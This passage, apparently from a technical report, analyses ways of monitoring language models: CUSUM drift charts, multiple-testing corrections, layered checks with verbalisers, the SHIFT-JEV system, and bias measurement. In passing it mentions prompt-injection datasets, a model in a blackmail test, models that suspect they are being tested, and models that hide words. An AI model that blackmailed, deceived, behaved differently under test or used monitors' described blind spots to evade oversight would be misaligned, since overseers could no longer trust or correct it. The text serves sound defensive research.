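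The model may make guesses about its users whether or not anyone reads them, and people can't object to an inference they don't know about. One participant said about the chatbot's picture of its users, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". A company that refuses to collect any information about groups also can't find out whether it treats them equally.

The privacy objection is strongest against stored guesses about individuals, and companies can do a lot without them. They can invent the people in paired applications. Karvonen and Marks's edit treats every applicant the same way and doesn't record anyone's race, since it needs labels only for the examples that define the direction. To measure real outcomes, a company could ask customers to volunteer the information, then report only totals. Because models guess so badly, this would probably be more accurate as well as more respectful.

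### What would settle a claim of bias

To show that a model discriminates by race, researchers would first need to find a gap in its decisions on paired applications, using prompts as detailed as the company's own. They would then need to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the groups in data not used to find it. Neutralising that direction should close most of the gap, while neutralising an unrelated direction of similar strength should not. The edited model should also still prefer strong applicants to weak ones, because a model that rejects everyone would show no gap either.

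Karvonen and Marks come close to this for four open models. For GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, they could measure only the gap because they couldn't edit those models. The companies that own them could run the missing test.

If the edit leaves the gap in place, the model may be using a substitute for race, such as a postcode, or may encode race in a way that the edit missed. The applicants are worse off in either case, so a bank shouldn't wait for an internal explanation before it acts on a gap. Neither measurement shows whether a difference is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two Gemma models' approval rates were 3–5 points higher when the loan application suggested good English. A bank would have to decide whether good English is a legitimate reason to lend or whether favouring it penalises immigrants.

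## Can many signals be watched without too many false alarms?

Suppose engineers take 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder and put each one on its own CUSUM chart. At the settings used earlier, a single chart raises a false alarm about once every 465 batches. Together, the charts raise

10,000 / 465 ≈ 21.5

false alarms per batch, even if the model and its users haven't changed at all. Correlated features don't lower this average. They only make the false alarms arrive in clusters. Engineers who get 21 alarms with every batch will soon stop reading them.

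A company could watch far fewer signals, but probably more than one or two. *GateWatch* (2026), which describes a system for running monitors alongside a language model, says production monitoring may need many probes at once. Each probe then has to be accurate, small, fast, and simple enough for engineers to see why it raised an alarm.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to make each chart harder to trigger. Each chart may raise only one false alarm per 4.65 million batches if all 10,000 together are to raise one per 465. By Siegmund's approximation, this means raising the threshold h from 5 to about 14.2, which increases the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 batches to about 29. This is a fairly good trade-off, since false alarms fall by a factor of 10,000 and the delay slightly less than triples.

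The delay grows so slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the average run length. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the limit that no method can beat when false alarms are very rare:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I

I is the average evidence of a change provided by each observation after it. For a normal curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. Watching 10,000 charts instead of one adds ln(10,000) = 9.2 to the numerator. Detection then takes about 18 more batches if δ is 1, but about 295 more if δ is 0.25. The remedy therefore adds little delay for large changes but a lot for small ones, which are the main reason to use CUSUM.

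A threshold of 14 also assumes that batch averages follow the normal curve far into its tail. A sparse feature is zero most of the time and occasionally large, so its batch averages may have a much heavier tail, and a few weeks of reference data is too little to estimate how heavy.

### Allowing a few false names in the list

Engineers may not need every alarm to be right. If an update changes 200 features and the monitor reports those 200 plus 10 others, the list is still useful. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported features that have not changed.

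Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, control this rate using the betting method described earlier, in which a growing total M is evidence of a change. They compute M for each of K streams and sort the streams from highest to lowest. They then report the top r streams, where r is the largest number for which the r-th value satisfies

M ≥ K / (α × r)

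The constant α sets how strict the rule is. The simulations used K = 100 and α = 0.05/400, so a stream that stood out alone needed an M of 800,000. If ten streams stood out together, each needed only 80,000.

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. In each run, 10 or 50 of the 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation. The delay is the average number of observations before the monitor simultaneously flagged 80% of the changed streams.

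| Rule | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for their number | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
| Same strict threshold for every stream | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| False discovery rate control | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

When 10 streams changed, false discovery rate control removed nearly half of the delay that the strict threshold had added. When 50 changed, it removed about four fifths. It suits an update that moves many features together, but helps much less with a fault that affects only one.

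If a monitor runs indefinitely, a chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes, and every stream it flags at that point is a false discovery. Engineers who check the list only at the first alarm can therefore have a false discovery rate of 100%, however strict the chart is. In the simulations, an older method kept the rate to 5% at any time chosen in advance. But when its list was read at the first alarm, an average of 62% of the flagged streams were false discoveries, in a test where half the streams eventually changed.

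Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted error grow with the time spent watching. A team that plans to watch 400 batches and accepts an error rate of 5% sets α to 0.05/400, as above, and may then stop and report at any point in those 400 batches.

### Pooling features into a few scores

Engineers can also combine the features before they look for a change. Suppose they average 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. If all 100 features rise by 0.1, a change too small to see in any one of them, the average also rises by 0.1, which is one standard deviation. But if a single feature rises by 1, the average rises by only 0.01, a tenth of its standard deviation, and the chart will probably take a long time to detect the change.

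One alternative is to run a CUSUM chart on each feature and add up the charts' values. This works well even if the features don't all change at the same time. Halme and Koivunen compared six more elaborate methods on 100 streams, keeping the total size of the change fixed and spreading it over 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams. Methods designed for changes in a few streams detected the change fastest when it was in one stream, but lost their advantage when it was spread over more streams. Halme and Koivunen suggest running a method for concentrated changes alongside one for widespread changes.

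A pooled alarm usually comes sooner than a list of changed streams, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas also found, but it doesn't identify what changed, so an engineer then has to check the separate features. In a language model, pooling features by meaning makes this easier. The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues reduced each activation to seven named traits, but a fall in "honesty" was still a poor guide to what had gone wrong.

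### Rare events

Even a single signal can produce too many false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose the probe from the earlier example reads a company's million conversations a day, and flags 90 of the 100 bad ones along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The company could run a second check on only the flagged conversations. If this check has 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it keeps 72 of the 90 bad conversations and about 400 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 15%, but the company misses 28 bad conversations instead of 10.

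At ten minutes each, people would need about 79 hours to review the remaining 472 conversations. Ten reviewers could do that in a day, while reviewing conversations based on the probe's flags alone would take more than 200 reviewers the same time.

The second check also makes changes over time easier to detect. If the number of bad conversations doubles to 200 a day, the probe's daily flags rise by about 90. These flags normally vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 100, so a CUSUM chart would need about 12 days to detect the rise. After the second check, the count rises by 72 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the chart would detect the rise in about two days.

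### Checks that make the same mistakes

All of this depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Many of the probe's false flags might be questions from security students, which sound like attacks. If the second check is also wrong about half of the probe's false flags, 5,000 of them remain and precision is only 1.4%. The company might miss this problem, because those 5,000 are just 0.5% of all traffic and the second check could still have a false-positive rate of 4% on ordinary conversations. To find out, engineers would have to measure the second check's false-positive rate on the conversations the probe wrongly flagged.

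The evidence on whether different checks make the same mistakes is mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that adding a language model's verdict to a probe's score improved the results even when the language model alone did worse than the probe, so the two were evidently wrong about different conversations. Kramár and colleagues cite work in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher, where the two would probably make different mistakes. But Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with cheaper models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and found that they make mistakes on the same items. Combining two checks that both read the text may therefore help less than combining a probe with a check that reads the text.

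### What translation costs

A verbaliser is much too expensive to be the first check. Anthropic's verbalisers write about 500 tokens for every activation. If the million conversations average 1,000 tokens each, translating every token would take

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 500 = 500 billion

tokens of output a day. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full translation impractical even for a single transcript once it exceeds about 10,000 tokens, and such transcripts are common in audits. They also rule out translating every token while a model is in production training, where probes and sparse autoencoders might be affordable.

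A company also has to train the verbaliser. For Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on two eight-processor machines raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

The verbalisers that Anthropic released for open models write shorter descriptions, about 130 tokens per activation, but Torrielli and colleagues still consider it impractical to translate every token in live monitoring. They tested whether an auditor could choose the right tokens before translating them. They ran the verbalisers of four open models on every token of the transcripts in four datasets, which produced 4.7 million descriptions. Two datasets contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model reads, and the other two contained lies or hidden words. Another language model judged whether each description was about the threat.

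Relevant descriptions were concentrated in the right places. In one of the prompt-injection datasets, tokens inside the planted instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to get a relevant description as tokens outside it.

The researchers then compared ways of predicting which tokens would be relevant. They tested thirteen signals from the model's computation, such as how uncertain it was about the next token or how far its activation had just moved. They also tested a much simpler method that used only the structure of the chat, such as who was speaking and how far into the transcript a token came. The simpler method predicted relevance better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, without running the model. The relationship between some signals and relevance also reversed between datasets. Uncertainty was low where descriptions mentioned a planted instruction,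 presumably because such instructions are fluent and predictable, but high where a model was withholding a word.

The next table shows how often an auditor got at least one relevant description after translating only 5% of the tokens, as a share of how often they got one after translating all of them.

| Dataset | Tokens chosen by chat structure | Tokens chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% |
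| Hidden words | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Tensor Trust (attempts to steal an access code) | 100% | 100% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | not given |

A twentyfold saving with so little loss probably overstates what a company could expect. The method learned from labelled transcripts in the same datasets, each of which puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, but a real attacker can put it elsewhere. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens. Auditors rely on repeated claims to separate true descriptions from false ones, and when the researchers required three relevant descriptions instead of one, the figure for hidden words fell to 56.8%.

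A relevant description can also appear when nothing is wrong. In Tensor Trust, the prompt tells the model to protect the access code, so descriptions mentioned the threat even when nobody was attacking. A monitor that raised an alarm at every such description would also flag most of the harmless transcripts.

### A monitor in layers

These compute requirements suggest an order for using the tools. First, a score that takes little compute, such as a probe's output or a count of visible errors, covers every conversation. A threshold or chart then turns the scores into alarms, and a second check removes most of the false ones. Finally, a verbaliser describes selected tokens from the remaining conversations. In the example above, describing 5% of the tokens in 472 conversations would take about 12 million output tokens a day instead of 500 billion.

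The descriptions suggest a cause, which the next layer has to test without the verbaliser. If the descriptions mention a belief that the user is Russian, engineers can search the training data for mismatched languages, as Anthropic did. If they mention a suspicion that the model is being tested, engineers can make the prompt look more like a real request and see whether the model behaves differently. A person then decides whether to retrain the model, restrict it, or accept the change.

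A verbaliser's translation shouldn't be able to cancel an alarm, because a verbaliser can miss even suspicions that appear in the model's written output, as one did in Anthropic's blackmail test.

Each layer that can dismiss a case also dismisses some real ones. If the first layer catches 90% of real cases and the second catches 80% of those, 72% remain, and a third layer that catches 90% of the remainder would leave about 65%. To find out what the first layer misses, a company would also need to send a random sample of unflagged conversations to the later checks.

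*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) implements part of this design for images. The system compares each new batch of pictures with recent ones and runs a CUSUM chart on the similarity. After an alarm, a larger model examines the most unusual pictures and classifies the cause as new kinds of object, a new setting, damaged images or a false alarm. Running the larger model only after an alarm keeps computation low. But the system acts on that model's diagnosis without checking it first.

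### SHIFT-JEV

The most informative system built for language models is *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026). It monitors models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. Each decision comes with a probability for every option.

The system uses three kinds of detector. CUSUM charts track scores such as the model's confidence, an estimated risk of error, and the distance between the input's activations and those of familiar inputs. A second test compares the recent distribution of risk scores with the usual one. A third counts how often the model assigned each label in the last 50 decisions and compares the counts with the labels' usual frequencies. The researchers set every alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a change would raise an alarm.

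They tested the detectors on streams of 200 ordinary items followed by 200 items of which a quarter, half or all came from a changed source. The table gives the detection rates for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, in that order, when all of the last 200 items came from the changed source.

| Detector | New subject area | Requests that fit no option | Changed mix of correct answers | Altered option list | False alarms |
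|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on distance from familiar inputs | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| CUSUM on estimated risk | 99%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 36%, 20% | 7%, 3% |
| Count of chosen labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

The CUSUM charts in the table detected new subjects and unfamiliar requests within about 2 to 13 items. They missed a change in the mix of correct answers, because each input still looked normal and the model stayed confident. The label count, which uses only the model's visible decisions, detected this change after about 36 items, so reading the model's internals would not have replaced watching its behaviour in this case.

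Across all detectors and both models, the observed false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%, with an average of 5.2%. Saeed and colleagues call their simulation somewhat optimistic, but given that average, it seems about right overall. The label count may be too sensitive on the larger model.

Combining detectors brings back the multiplicity problem. Saeed and colleagues recommend running the distance chart and the label count together. On the larger model, these had false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, so at least one would raise a false alarm in about 14.5% of unchanged streams if their errors are independent. Even a 5% limit per stream allows many false alarms in a large service. A service that makes a million decisions a day would have 2,500 streams of 400 decisions, and at 5% it would have about 125 false alarms a day.

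SHIFT-JEV can tolerate more false alarms than most monitors because its first response is mild. After an alarm, the model answers only when its estimated risk is lower than usual and leaves the other items for someone else. On MMLU questions, 44% of the smaller model's streams had more than 10% wrong answers, compared with 98% under a simpler system that didn't respond to alarms. For the larger model, the share fell only from 100% to 84%. In one test of requests that fit no option, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%.

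The system covers only the layers of a layered monitor that need the least compute. It has no verbaliser and no separate test of the cause. The researchers created many of the changes artificially, and the detection results come from one training run of each model.

### Counts from live systems

Companies that already use layered monitors could show whether the monitors work by publishing results for each layer. For a given month, they would report how many conversations the first score covered, how many it flagged, how many flags each later check dismissed, and how many flags human reviewers confirmed. They would also report how long each confirmed problem had lasted before the alarm. OpenAI's delay for the September breach was 15 minutes, but outsiders can't judge the monitor without also knowing how many false alarms it raised and what it missed.

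Misses are the hardest to measure. In the example above, 28 bad conversations a day go unnoticed among almost a million. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 3% chance of finding one. Companies therefore need to plant test cases in live traffic without telling the reviewers. With about 310 planted cases, they could measure a recall of 72% to within 5 percentage points, provided the cases resemble real ones. To test drift monitoring, companies could deliberately strengthen a trait in a small, supervised deployment and time how long the alarm takes to go off.

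The same test cases should also go through a simpler monitor with the same budget, such as a probe followed directly by human review. If that monitor catches as many of them just as quickly, the translation layer isn't worth using to raise alarms, though investigators might still want it to find causes.
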